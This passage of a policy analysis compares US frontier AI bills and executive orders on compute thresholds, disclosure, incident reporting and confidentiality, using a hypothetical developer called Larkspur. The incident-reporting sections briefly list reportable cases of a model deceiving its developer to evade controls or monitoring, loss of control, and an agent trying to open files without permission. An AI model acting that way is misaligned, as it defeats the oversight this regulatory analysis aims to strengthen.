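| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Attorney general | Before offering an AI system in the United States | Yes | Injunction only | Senate committee |

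All of these bills would require a company to identify itself to a federal office and submit a fixed set of information, as the FRONTIER Act's register would. All except S.3312 would also create a public list or web page. Members of both parties therefore seem to accept compulsory filing as an ordinary tool of regulation, at least when officials cannot refuse the filing.

The main difference is in who has to file. Most of these duties depend on copyrighted works, the use of a system or the developer's nationality, none of which reliably indicates how dangerous a model is. Only Beyer's bill bases its duty on dangerous capabilities, and only its 2026 version adds the 10^26 threshold. None of the bills would have the government or an independent assessor test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release.

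A copyright notice could still be useful alongside a frontier register. If the Register of Copyrights asked for each model's name, officials could compare the notices with the FRONTIER Act's list of companies. They could then contact any company that repeatedly filed notices for large new models but never appeared on the frontier register, though it might be too small to qualify.

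## Which models and developers would have been covered

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework gave only examples of what it would cover, GPT-4 and facial recognition. The main frontier AI texts that followed (the 2024 framework, S.5616, S.2938 and the FRONTIER Act as introduced) all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly a fifth of the threshold in Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill. The bill would therefore not have covered GPT-4, the only model the two senators named in 2023.

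### Where the number came from

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a temporary threshold until the Commerce Department could define a better one. The order did not explain the choice of figure. In practice, the threshold excluded GPT-4 and its rivals and would first have covered the next generation of models.

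Romney's group adopted the order's figure of 10^26 operations as an initial threshold in April 2024 and kept it in S.5616. Their definition of a large data centre also matches the order's, including a networking speed above 100 gigabits a second. Hawley and Blumenthal used the same figure in S.2938, eight months after President Trump revoked the order. Their bill and the FRONTIER Act also repeat the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which refers to two ways that chips handle numbers.

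None of the sponsors copied the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

### Estimating a model's compute

A dense model uses all its parameters (another word for its weights) on every token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual estimate for such a model is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

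Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so all four texts would cover it if it met their other tests. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes only 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so none of them would cover it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is close to this second case, with Epoch AI estimating 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

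Unlike dense models, many newer models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and only that share counts in the formula. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold.

Developers can calculate their compute from their own records, but outsiders often lack the figures. In those cases, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used 6.4 × 10^25 operations. With an error of that size, the true figure could be 1.4 × 10^26, so an official could not have told from the outside whether the model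 was above the threshold.

### Training that comes later

Suppose Larkspur uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, in which its model learns to predict text. It then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding and is trained to repeat what worked. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so Larkspur exceeds the threshold only if both stages count.

The FRONTIER Act expressly counts both, along with fine-tuning and other substantial modifications, according to the bill text published by Trahan's office. Larkspur's model would cross the threshold two-thirds of the way through its reinforcement learning. A model released just below the threshold could also cross it later through an update.

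The other texts are less clear:

- S.5616 refers to the "total quantity" of compute that trained a model, in the U.S. Senate text, which suggests that both stages count.
- S.2938 leaves out the word "total". Reinforcement learning is a kind of training, so the Department of Energy would probably count it, but Larkspur could dispute this. The bill also defines computing power, in the U.S. Senate text, to include what it takes to "validate, deploy, and run" models. A court would probably ignore those uses, because the threshold concerns what a system "was trained using".
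- The 2024 framework did not address the question, and a bill would have had to settle it.
- Under the 2023 framework the sum would not matter, because the licensing body would have compared the finished model with GPT-4.

This ambiguity hardly mattered in 2023, when most developers used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later stages of training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods for training models to reason, which appeared around September 2024, made it worthwhile to use far more compute in those later stages. California's frontier AI law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, has a counting rule almost identical to the one in the FRONTIER Act.

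Training compute is harder to count when a model learns from a larger one. Epoch AI asks whether the compute for a small model should include the training of a larger model that generated its data. Suppose Larkspur trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and uses its answers to train a second model with 5 × 10^25, which it releases. S.5616 would probably cover neither model, because the public can't use the first and the second was trained with too little compute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first model would make Larkspur a frontier developer, but Larkspur would not have to publish a report on the second model, which is the one its customers use.

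The texts also differ on whether someone who adapts another developer's model counts as a developer. A university laboratory might spend $500 fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. S.5616 counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, so the laboratory would have to run the government's evaluation before sharing its version. S.2938 would count the laboratory only if it had substantially modified the model, and $500 of fine-tuning might not qualify. The FRONTIER Act includes the original training run in the fine-tuned model's total operations, so the laboratory might also become a frontier developer, though it could argue that it had not trained the model in the ordinary sense.

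### Tests of purpose and audience

S.5616 adds two conditions to the compute threshold. A model must be accessible to users in the United States. It must also be either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.

The second of those alternatives would have covered very few models. In 2025, Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none, so to be covered, a model would have needed at least ten times the compute of any publicly known biology model. The executive order's lower threshold would have covered ESM3, a 2024 protein model trained with about 10^24 operations.

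The FRONTIER Act applies only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data and be adaptable to many tasks. A model that only designed proteins would be exempt at any size. S.2938 does not limit coverage by a model's purpose, so it would cover a weather model above the threshold.

The table assumes that each model is available in the United States.

| Model | 2023 framework | 2024 framework | S.5616 | S.2938 | FRONTIER Act |
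|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Probably | No | No | No | No |
| 8 × 10^25 pretraining, 3 × 10^25 reinforcement learning | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology-only model, 1.2 × 10^26 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
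| Weather-only model, 1.2 × 10^26 | Probably not | No | No | Yes | No |

### Revenue and spending

Only the FRONTIER Act also classifies developers by their revenue and AI spending. Any developer that trains a model above the threshold has some duties, and there are two upper tiers. Large developers have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. For very large developers, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025 on computing for research and training, so OpenAI would have passed the $10 billion spending threshold in two years.

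A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. Suppose a company raises $15 billion from investors, spends $12 billion of it on AI development over three years and sells nothing. It has spent enough for the top tier, but investment does not count as revenue, so it stays in the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents, but would not have to register, publish a safety framework or hire an auditor.

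A developer could train a model above the threshold before selling any product. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, announced in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so it did not plan to sell anything before building one. It is not publicly known whether the company has trained a model above the threshold.

The laboratory might be covered unintentionally, because the sponsors did not define gross revenue. At 4% interest, $2 billion in the bank earns $80 million a year. If interest counts, the laboratory would pass the $50 million test in under eight months, though its revenue would still be far below $5 billion.

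A rich parent company might not change the result either. The bill adds in affiliates' revenue and spending, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition leaves out a parent that owns the laboratory directly. This looks like a drafting error, and a court might correct it.

Sponsors usually add revenue tests to protect small companies. In the FRONTIER Act, the spending test already protects them, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not small. The revenue test mainly exempts well-funded laboratories without customers, and the sponsors could drop it from both tiers. California's law leaves a bigger gap for such laboratories because it uses only a revenue test, set at $500 million a year.

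### Who could change the tests

Under S.5616, only Congress could change the definition. The Secretary of Commerce would have to base regular recommendations on what models can do, and so could propose replacing the compute threshold with a test of dangerous capabilities.

S.2938 lets the Secretary of Energy write a new definition by rule, but the rule takes effect only after a joint resolution approving it becomes law. Like a bill, a joint resolution needs the votes of both chambers and the president's signature, and S.2938 includes no fast-track procedure. The Secretary's rule would at least give Congress a finished text to vote on.

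The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three bills that would let an official change the thresholds without Congress. The Under Secretary could only raise them, and would have to decide at least every two years whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

The instructions for using this power could support either raising or lowering a threshold. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the power as calibrated "to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but raising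 a threshold can only reduce the number of those developers it covers.

California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes, according to JD Supra. It can recommend making the definitions broader or narrower.

### More models above the line

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80 depending on investment and competition, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection counts only notable models and treats all versions built on one pretraining run as a single model, so an agency that had to handle each version separately would have more work.

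The projection implies more than 50 new models a year between 2027 and 2030, which would be harder to manage under some bills than others. Under S.2938, the Department of Energy would have to test all of them. The office in S.5616 could choose which to review, but might let a dangerous one through. The growth would hardly affect the FRONTIER Act's register, which lists companies rather than models.

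Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, the largest training run would pass 10^28 in early 2027. A model at the threshold would then use less than 1% of the compute of the largest run. The growth is uneven, though. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the 2025 slowdown to a chip shortage and the discovery of more efficient ways to improve models, and predicted that the slowdown would be temporary.

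The largest known AI data centre now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so at full speed the whole site could do 10^26 operations in under 19 hours.

Reaching the threshold is also getting cheaper. AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fell to match, a 10^26 training run that might cost $56 million today would cost about $25 million in two years. More companies could then train a frontier model while spending far less than the $1 billion in the spending test, and the FRONTIER Act's register would leave out a growing share of frontier developers.

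### Dangerous models below the line

Raising the threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the improvement from better algorithms at about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running models, which is only indirect evidence about training. A researcher at Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level, so its estimate applies to the most efficient developers.

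| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Time until 10^25 operations achieve what 10^26 did |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | About 25 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | About 7 months |

Even the slowest of these rates would quickly undermine a fixed threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. With a threefold improvement, a model trained with the same compute a year later would match one that takes 1.1 × 10^26 operations today. The later model would be as capable as a covered model, but none of the bills would apply to it.

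Small developers may not catch up this fast, for two reasons. Much of the improvement may come from training on better data, including the output of larger models, which someone has to build first. Some innovations also help more at larger scales. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds for frontier models, models far below the threshold would gain less than the averages suggest.

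Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If developers train open-weight models with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2, the bills could leave out models that are only months behind the ones they cover, even though nobody can recall open-weight models once they are released.

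A power to lower the threshold would help, but using it would also cover many harmless models of the same size. Beyer's 2026 transparency bill avoids this by making compute one of several alternative tests. The frontier bills could similarly use compute to determine who must file before training, and capability to determine which smaller models to add later.

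## What developers would have had to disclose, and to whom

A developer that trained a model above the 10^26 threshold would have to give the government very different information under each text. S.2938 would let the Department of Energy ask for a complete copy of the model. Under H.R.9925, the FRONTIER Act, the developer would give officials a registration form that names an investor who owns 5% of the company but does not name any model. The table compares both bills with S.5616 and the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework, using the introduced version of H.R.9925.

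| Item | 2023 framework | S.5616 | S.2938 | H.R.9925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and contacts | Company registers; details undefined | Written notice before release; details undefined | No filing | Names, addresses and three contacts |
| Ownership | Not mentioned | Not mentioned for developers | Not mentioned | Owners of 5% or more (private) or 50% or more (public) |
| Training compute | Not mentioned | On request during a review | On request | Not listed |
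| Training data | Essential facts, for users and deployers | Evaluation may cover types of data; more on request | The data itself, on request | Not listed |
| Code and weights | Not mentioned | Evaluation may cover weights; code and weights on request during a review | On request | Auditors and IVOs only, where reasonably necessary |
| Evaluation results | Facts on accuracy and safety, for users and deployers | Results of a government-designed evaluation | Department runs the tests | Results of the developer's own risk assessments |
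| Security measures | Not mentioned | Report on following federal standards | On request | Described in a public safety framework |
| Incidents | Reporting programme; public database | No duty | Only on request | Report within 72 hours |
| Risks from internal use | Not mentioned | No duty | Only on request | Summary every three months from large developers |

### A copy of the model or a report about it

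The Senate text of S.2938 would let the department request a model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its training and architecture. With the weights and the software, officials could run the model on their own computers and attack it as often as they liked. They could also use the training data to check whether the model had already seen the answers to their test questions, which would inflate its scores.

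Officials would not receive any of this automatically. If Larkspur ran an alarming experiment and told nobody, they would have no particular reason to ask for the results.

Under S.5616, Larkspur would disclose less, but it would send most of it without being asked. It would submit the release notice, the evaluation results, and a report on how it had followed the red-teaming and cybersecurity standards. According to the U.S. Senate text, the office would have to design an evaluation that can assess a model's weights and the types of data the model was trained on. Because Larkspur would run the evaluation itself, it might report that its training data included two million biology papers without supplying the papers or the weights.

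If the under secretary opened a review, Larkspur would have to provide any additional materials the under secretary considered necessary. The clause does not name the model's weights, but it is broad enough to include a copy of them. The power applies only to someone seeking to deploy a model, so officials could not use it to examine a model Larkspur meant to keep in-house.

Most of the disclosures in the 2023 framework, published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, would go to users, companies deploying the models, and independent researchers. Developers would explain their models' training data, accuracy, safety and limitations to users and deploying companies. Researchers would get access to the data they needed to evaluate a model's performance. None of the three bills gives researchers a similar right.

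### The register and the technical reports in H.R.9925

The registration statement in H.R.9925 covers the company, and the technical information goes into separate reports. According to the bill text published by Trahan's office, a private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did at any time in the past five years. A developer that is publicly traded, or whose ultimate parent is, must name only those who own at least 50%. A laboratory inside a listed technology company might therefore name only its parent.

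The difference matters less than it seems, because US securities law already requires people who own more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stake. The 5% threshold is a bigger weakness for private companies. A foreign fund with 4.9% of Larkspur and a seat on its board would not appear in the statement.

Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model. The report gives the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It also includes any catastrophic-risk assessments done under the developer's safety framework, their results, and how much outsiders took part. But only large developers must have a safety framework, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could publish a complete report that contained nothing about the model's risks.

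Developers would not have to state in any of these documents how much compute they used. The Under Secretary would therefore have to review the compute threshold without a count of the models just above it. Under Beyer's 2026 transparency bill, developers would report the compute they used, but to the Federal Trade Commission.

### Reporting incidents

H.R.9925 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

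- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last of these excludes deception that testers set out to provoke. The sponsors did not define loss of control.

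If an engineer at an AI developer discovered at 9 a.m. on Tuesday that someone had copied a model's weights, the company would have to report it by 9 a.m. on Friday, 72 hours after it knew enough to reasonably believe the copying had occurred. The report would have to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies as reportable and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, such as the suspected thief's identity, and the company could correct the report later.

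If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, but still has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Law enforcement might therefore know about the danger two days before the officials who could recommend an emergency order.

Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another schedule agreed with the Under Secretary. None of the other three texts requires regular reports on these risks. Larkspur would write the summary itself and would not have to attach the underlying test results.

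Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, which would help an employee who thought their company was hiding one. But the bill would not require the Under Secretary to review these reports, as it would for developers' reports. It also lacks the whistleblower protections that the Future of Privacy Forum described in the sponsors' June draft.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a broader reporting duty. He introduced the bill on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, or less if serious harm was imminent or under way. The Secretary would use capabilities or other thresholds to decide which models to cover, and could fine a developer up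 to $2 million a day.

Moran's bill covers dangerous capabilities as well as events. If Larkspur's August tests showed that its model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, Larkspur would have to tell the Secretary within a week. Under H.R.9925, that result would not count as an incident, because nobody had been harmed and the developer still had control. Officials might not learn of it until the release report in October, unless Larkspur was already using the model internally and included the result in a quarterly summary.

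Developers would also have to report near misses, in which only luck prevented harm. Suppose a criminal uses Larkspur's model to plan an attack on a water company, and the attack fails only because the company happened to be replacing its computers that day. Larkspur would have to report this if it found out and the attack would have posed a serious risk to the public. It would also have to report a failed attempt to steal its weights if the thief had a credible chance of success. H.R.9925 would not require the first report, and would require the second only if the thief had gained access to the weights.

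Some of Moran's categories are poorly drafted. A developer must report a model that can greatly speed up AI research, but only if it has shown this ability "when unprompted". Engineers normally tell a model what to work on, so a company could automate most of its research without having anything to report. The category on evading oversight is too broad because it sets no minimum level of seriousness. Read literally, it could include a coding agent that tries to open a file without permission. A developer running thousands of agents might have to report such attempts every day, and officials could miss an important report among them. The Secretary could reduce this problem through regulations, which the bill says must limit undue burdens.

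### Who could read the filings

Access to the documents in H.R.9925 varies widely. State attorneys general can opt in to receive some of them.

| Document | Public | Under Secretary | State attorneys general who opt in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration statement | Name on a list, without contacts; owners unclear | Yes | Same as the public |
| Safety framework and release reports | Yes, with redactions | Unredacted | Same as the public |
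| Annual audit report | Summary and redacted report | Unclear whether redacted | Redacted |
| Incident reports | No | Yes | Yes |
| Internal-use summaries | No | Yes | Yes |
| IVO assessments | Summary and redacted report | Unredacted | Unclear whether redacted |

Developers could redact their publications to protect trade secrets, security, public safety or their risk-prevention measures. They would have to justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

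The rules for audits are inconsistent. Section 4(c) gives the Under Secretary a redacted audit report, but section 4(f) requires an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions. Since Larkspur must publish its audit report, section 4(f) seems to apply. A company with an unfavorable audit could still argue that section 4(c) takes priority because it deals specifically with audits.

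If Larkspur supplied a model to a defence agency under a confidentiality agreement, it could delay publishing the release report until it released the model more openly. It would have to send the report to the Under Secretary in the meantime.

From January 2028, the Under Secretary would send the president and Congress an annual report on incidents, without naming the companies. There are so few frontier developers that readers might still easily guess which one had, for example, lost its weights.

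Under Moran's bill, members of Congress would learn of reports much sooner. The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of a report about an imminent or continuing danger. Other notices would be due within 30 days, but that clause refers to supplemental reports, probably because of a drafting error, so Congress might never hear about an ordinary first report.

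S.5616 would keep developers' filings within the government. The reviewing office could involve other agencies, and Congress would get annual statistics on the number of reviews and their outcomes. Under S.2938, each developer would see the report on its own model and Congress would see the department's plan, but the testing would be classified. If a developer's report was also classified, its engineers might need security clearances to learn what they had to fix.

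State attorneys general have no role in S.5616 or S.2938. The 2023 framework raised the possibility of letting them enforce its rules but did not specify which filings they could see. H.R.9925 would give them access to federal incident reports but bar states from imposing new reporting duties. The sponsors aimed that restriction partly at California's frontier AI law, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

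### Trade secrets, security and honest reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons why developers might resist reporting. Rivals could learn their commercial secrets, bad news could damage their reputations, and the reports could expose them to lawsuits. The government might also fail to protect the information. Three of the paper's ten authors worked on it at Google DeepMind, but the paper favours reporting and suggests ways to reduce these risks.

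They would protect trade secrets mainly by giving different readers different information. Governments would see how developers train their models, while other developers and independent experts would see only information about risks and safeguards. H.R.9925 protects trade secrets partly by collecting little information about training. Larkspur can make auditors read the sensitive records they need on its premises and forbid them to take notes. An IVO must accept reasonable security rules too, but its report must describe any serious limits on what it could see.

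S.2938 would collect the most sensitive material and has no confidentiality clause. Existing law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, and the classified setting would help protect the material. Neither would necessarily stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the department's computers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If the department kept copies of every frontier model, a thief could take them all in one break-in. Letting officials test models on the developers' own computers would avoid this, but it would give developers more opportunity to watch or interfere with the tests.

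S.5616 leaves the confidentiality procedures for the under secretary to write later, so Larkspur could not tell from the bill how many people would see its evaluation results. Those results could themselves be dangerous if they showed which steps in making a pathogen the model performed well on.

Journalists and competitors might also request filings under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records. H.R.9925 exempts the IVOs' assessments from FOIA, but has no such clause for incident reports, internal-use summaries or the unredacted copies of developers' publications. FOIA's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably protect much of this material. But a requester could argue that Congress deliberately left these documents out when it exempted the assessments.

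Incident reports might also become public through state records laws. H.R.9925 requires the Under Secretary to limit access to the reports to staff who need them, but it places no similar duty on the states that receive copies. Moran's bill exempts its reports from both FOIA and state disclosure laws.

His bill also gives developers the most protection against having their reports used against them. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and governments could not use the information to regulate or penalize the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still use it to respond to or prevent a danger. Under H.R.9925, by contrast, Larkspur's report of a theft could go to dozens of state attorneys general, who could search it for evidence of poor security.

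Kolt and colleagues recommend legal protection of this kind because developers might otherwise hide what they know. Someone harmed by one of Larkspur's models could still sue, but would have to prove the case without the report, which might be the clearest account of what happened. The protection would be easier to defend if it covered only the report itself and left regulators free to use its contents, since an official who learns of careless security should be able to act before it becomes an emergency.

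Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results can also discourage testing. This is a serious weakness in Moran's bill, which requires developers to report a dangerous capability only if they know or reasonably believe that their model has one, and doesn't require them to look for one. S.5616 and S.2938 avoid the problem by requiring tests. H.R.9925 partly avoids it by requiring large developers to assess their models for catastrophic risks, though they choose their own methods.

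Kolt and colleagues also want a shared system that passes developers' warnings to every developer that contributes to it. None of the bills creates one. If Larkspur found a way to bypass the safety training of nearly every frontier model, its rivals would have to wait for Larkspur or an official to tell them.

### A sample filing under two bills

Suppose Larkspur plans to release a model called Lark-3 on 12 October. Its registration statement under H.R.9925 and its notice and evaluation results under S.5616 might contain the following. S.5616 does not specify what the notice must contain, so this example assumes it would include the model's name and release date.

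| Item | H.R.9925, filed 30 June | S.5616, filed 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Larkspur AI, Inc., also trading as Larkspur Labs | Larkspur AI, Inc. |
| US offices | Denver (headquarters), Boston | Not required |
| Owners of 5% or more | Maya Lindqvist, Alder Ventures, Tern Sovereign Fund | Not required |
| Former owners of 5% or more | Quill Partners | Not required |
| Contacts | Three people, with contact details | Not specified |
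| Model and planned release | Not required | Lark-3, 12 October |
| Biological evaluation | Not required | Graduates complete two of ten steps without the model and six with it |
| Chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber evaluations | Not required | No increase over the baseline |
| Types of training data | Not required | Web pages, computer code, biology papers |

An official could learn from the H.R.9925 statement whom to call in an emergency and that a foreign government's fund owns part of Larkspur. The statement does not reveal that Lark-3 exists. It must name the owners but need not give the size of their stakes, so the official could not tell whether the fund owns 6% or 60%.

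More than three months before the release, an official reading the S.5616 filing would know that Lark-3 gives graduates substantial help towards a pathogen, and could open a review. The official would not learn about the Tern fund. During a review, the office could ask who owned Larkspur, but Larkspur might reply that its shareholders were irrelevant to what the model could do.

Larkspur would also eventually disclose the biological result under H.R.9925, in its release report. It could remove the figures from the public version for safety reasons, but would have to send them to the Under Secretary. The report might not arrive until 12 October, by which time customers could already be using the model.

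Neither filing would show how much compute Larkspur used, and neither would necessarily show how reliable the biological result was. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers report the size of the testing team, the testers' skills and whether they gave the model extra training or specialized biology tools. Six steps completed by beginners in an afternoon would be much more alarming than the same number completed by experts in a month. The office in S.5616 could specify these details in its evaluation so that results from different companies were comparable. Under H.R.9925, Larkspur would design its own assessment, and a rival with an equally dangerous model could report a lower number by using a less rigorous test.

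## Reporting to the government under executive orders

Since 2023, two presidents have obtained information about frontier models without a new act of Congress. Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order developers to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order and, in June 2026, invited developers to give the government early access to their models. Ten days later, Trump's Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

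A president can use an executive order to direct how federal agencies use powers they already have. The order can't create a new crime or give an agency a power that no law supports, so both presidents had to rely on older laws or on the companies' consent.

### Biden's order and the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president act to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. It includes a power to demand information for studies of industry. Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to use the act to make developers report, according to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal. Companies developing the largest models, or showing an intent to, would have to report on:

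- current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protected
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster would have to report its location and total computing power. Larkspur would therefore have reported its March training run in advance, but this reporting duty gave officials no power to stop the run or the October release.

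Commerce later explained the link to defence in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI, so the government needed to know whether the best models would be reliable, hard to hack and available to them. It also needed to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the reporting requirement went beyond the Defense Production Act, which earlier presidents had used for tangible supply and production crises. The objection would be stronger against a licensing requirement, because the act expressly allows the government to collect information. But a chatbot's test results are less closely related to defence production than a count of aircraft parts is, and a court might have agreed with Mercatus that the act did not cover them.

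S.5616 reused the order's 10^26 threshold and its definition of a large computing cluster, but not its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". To meet that definition, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and satisfy a criterion for dangerous performance much like the one in Don Beyer's transparency bill of December 2023.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system. Companies would email the bureau every quarter about any training run above the threshold or any large computing cluster they planned for the next six months.

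If Larkspur had decided by early October to start training on 1 March, it would have had to tell the bureau by 15 October, more than four months ahead. The bureau would then have sent questions, and Larkspur would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. Once Larkspur had no more large runs or clusters to report, it would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

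A developer would not have had to file a separate notice when it released a model. Unless the bureau had asked for the release date, it might have learned it from the news, even if it had known about the model since the previous autumn.

The proposal expressly covered planned training runs, which made it clearer than S.2938 about models still in training. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting them as one.

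The reporting burden would have been small. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 respondents, that would be about 333 hours each.

Comments were due by 11 October 2024. In mid-November, the rule was still a proposal, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policies. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction that had prompted the proposal.

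### What companies actually reported

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the largest models, and its later proposal confirms that it collected answers. On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that these companies now had to share vital information with the government, especially the results of safety tests.

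The companies' answers remain largely unknown. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), a review of how agencies had carried out the order, found that Commerce did not disclose what companies had told it. The reviewers thought security could justify some secrecy, and they found enough public evidence to rate the reporting requirement as in progress. Holmes asked NIST for the companies' reports in a public records request, *AI disclosures*, which was still unanswered in March 2025. NIST may have had little to hand over because another part of Commerce had run the survey, and the Defense Production Act also restricts the release of such information.

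The first reports probably covered plans and computing clusters more than finished models. As late as September 2024, the bureau wrote that the compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

The survey shows Congress that an agency can identify and question frontier developers without a public register, but not whether the developers' answers were complete or useful to officials.

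### The voluntary order of June 2026

Trump postponed signing a new AI order planned for 21 May 2026, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered compulsory reviews of new models but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. The May draft asked developers to give the government access to models for up to 90 days before release. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut this to 30 days and made no other important change, according to *Oversight by Invitation*, a law firm's analysis (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

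The order required agencies to develop a secret test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", so a model that was very good at biology but poor at hacking might not qualify. Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access, with protections for confidential information, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

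The 30 days end when a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, not when it releases the model to the public. If Larkspur gave the model to its partners on 12 September, a month before the public, the government could have it from 13 August. But Loring and colleagues point out that the order does not define trusted partners, which gives developers considerable control over when, or whether, the period starts.

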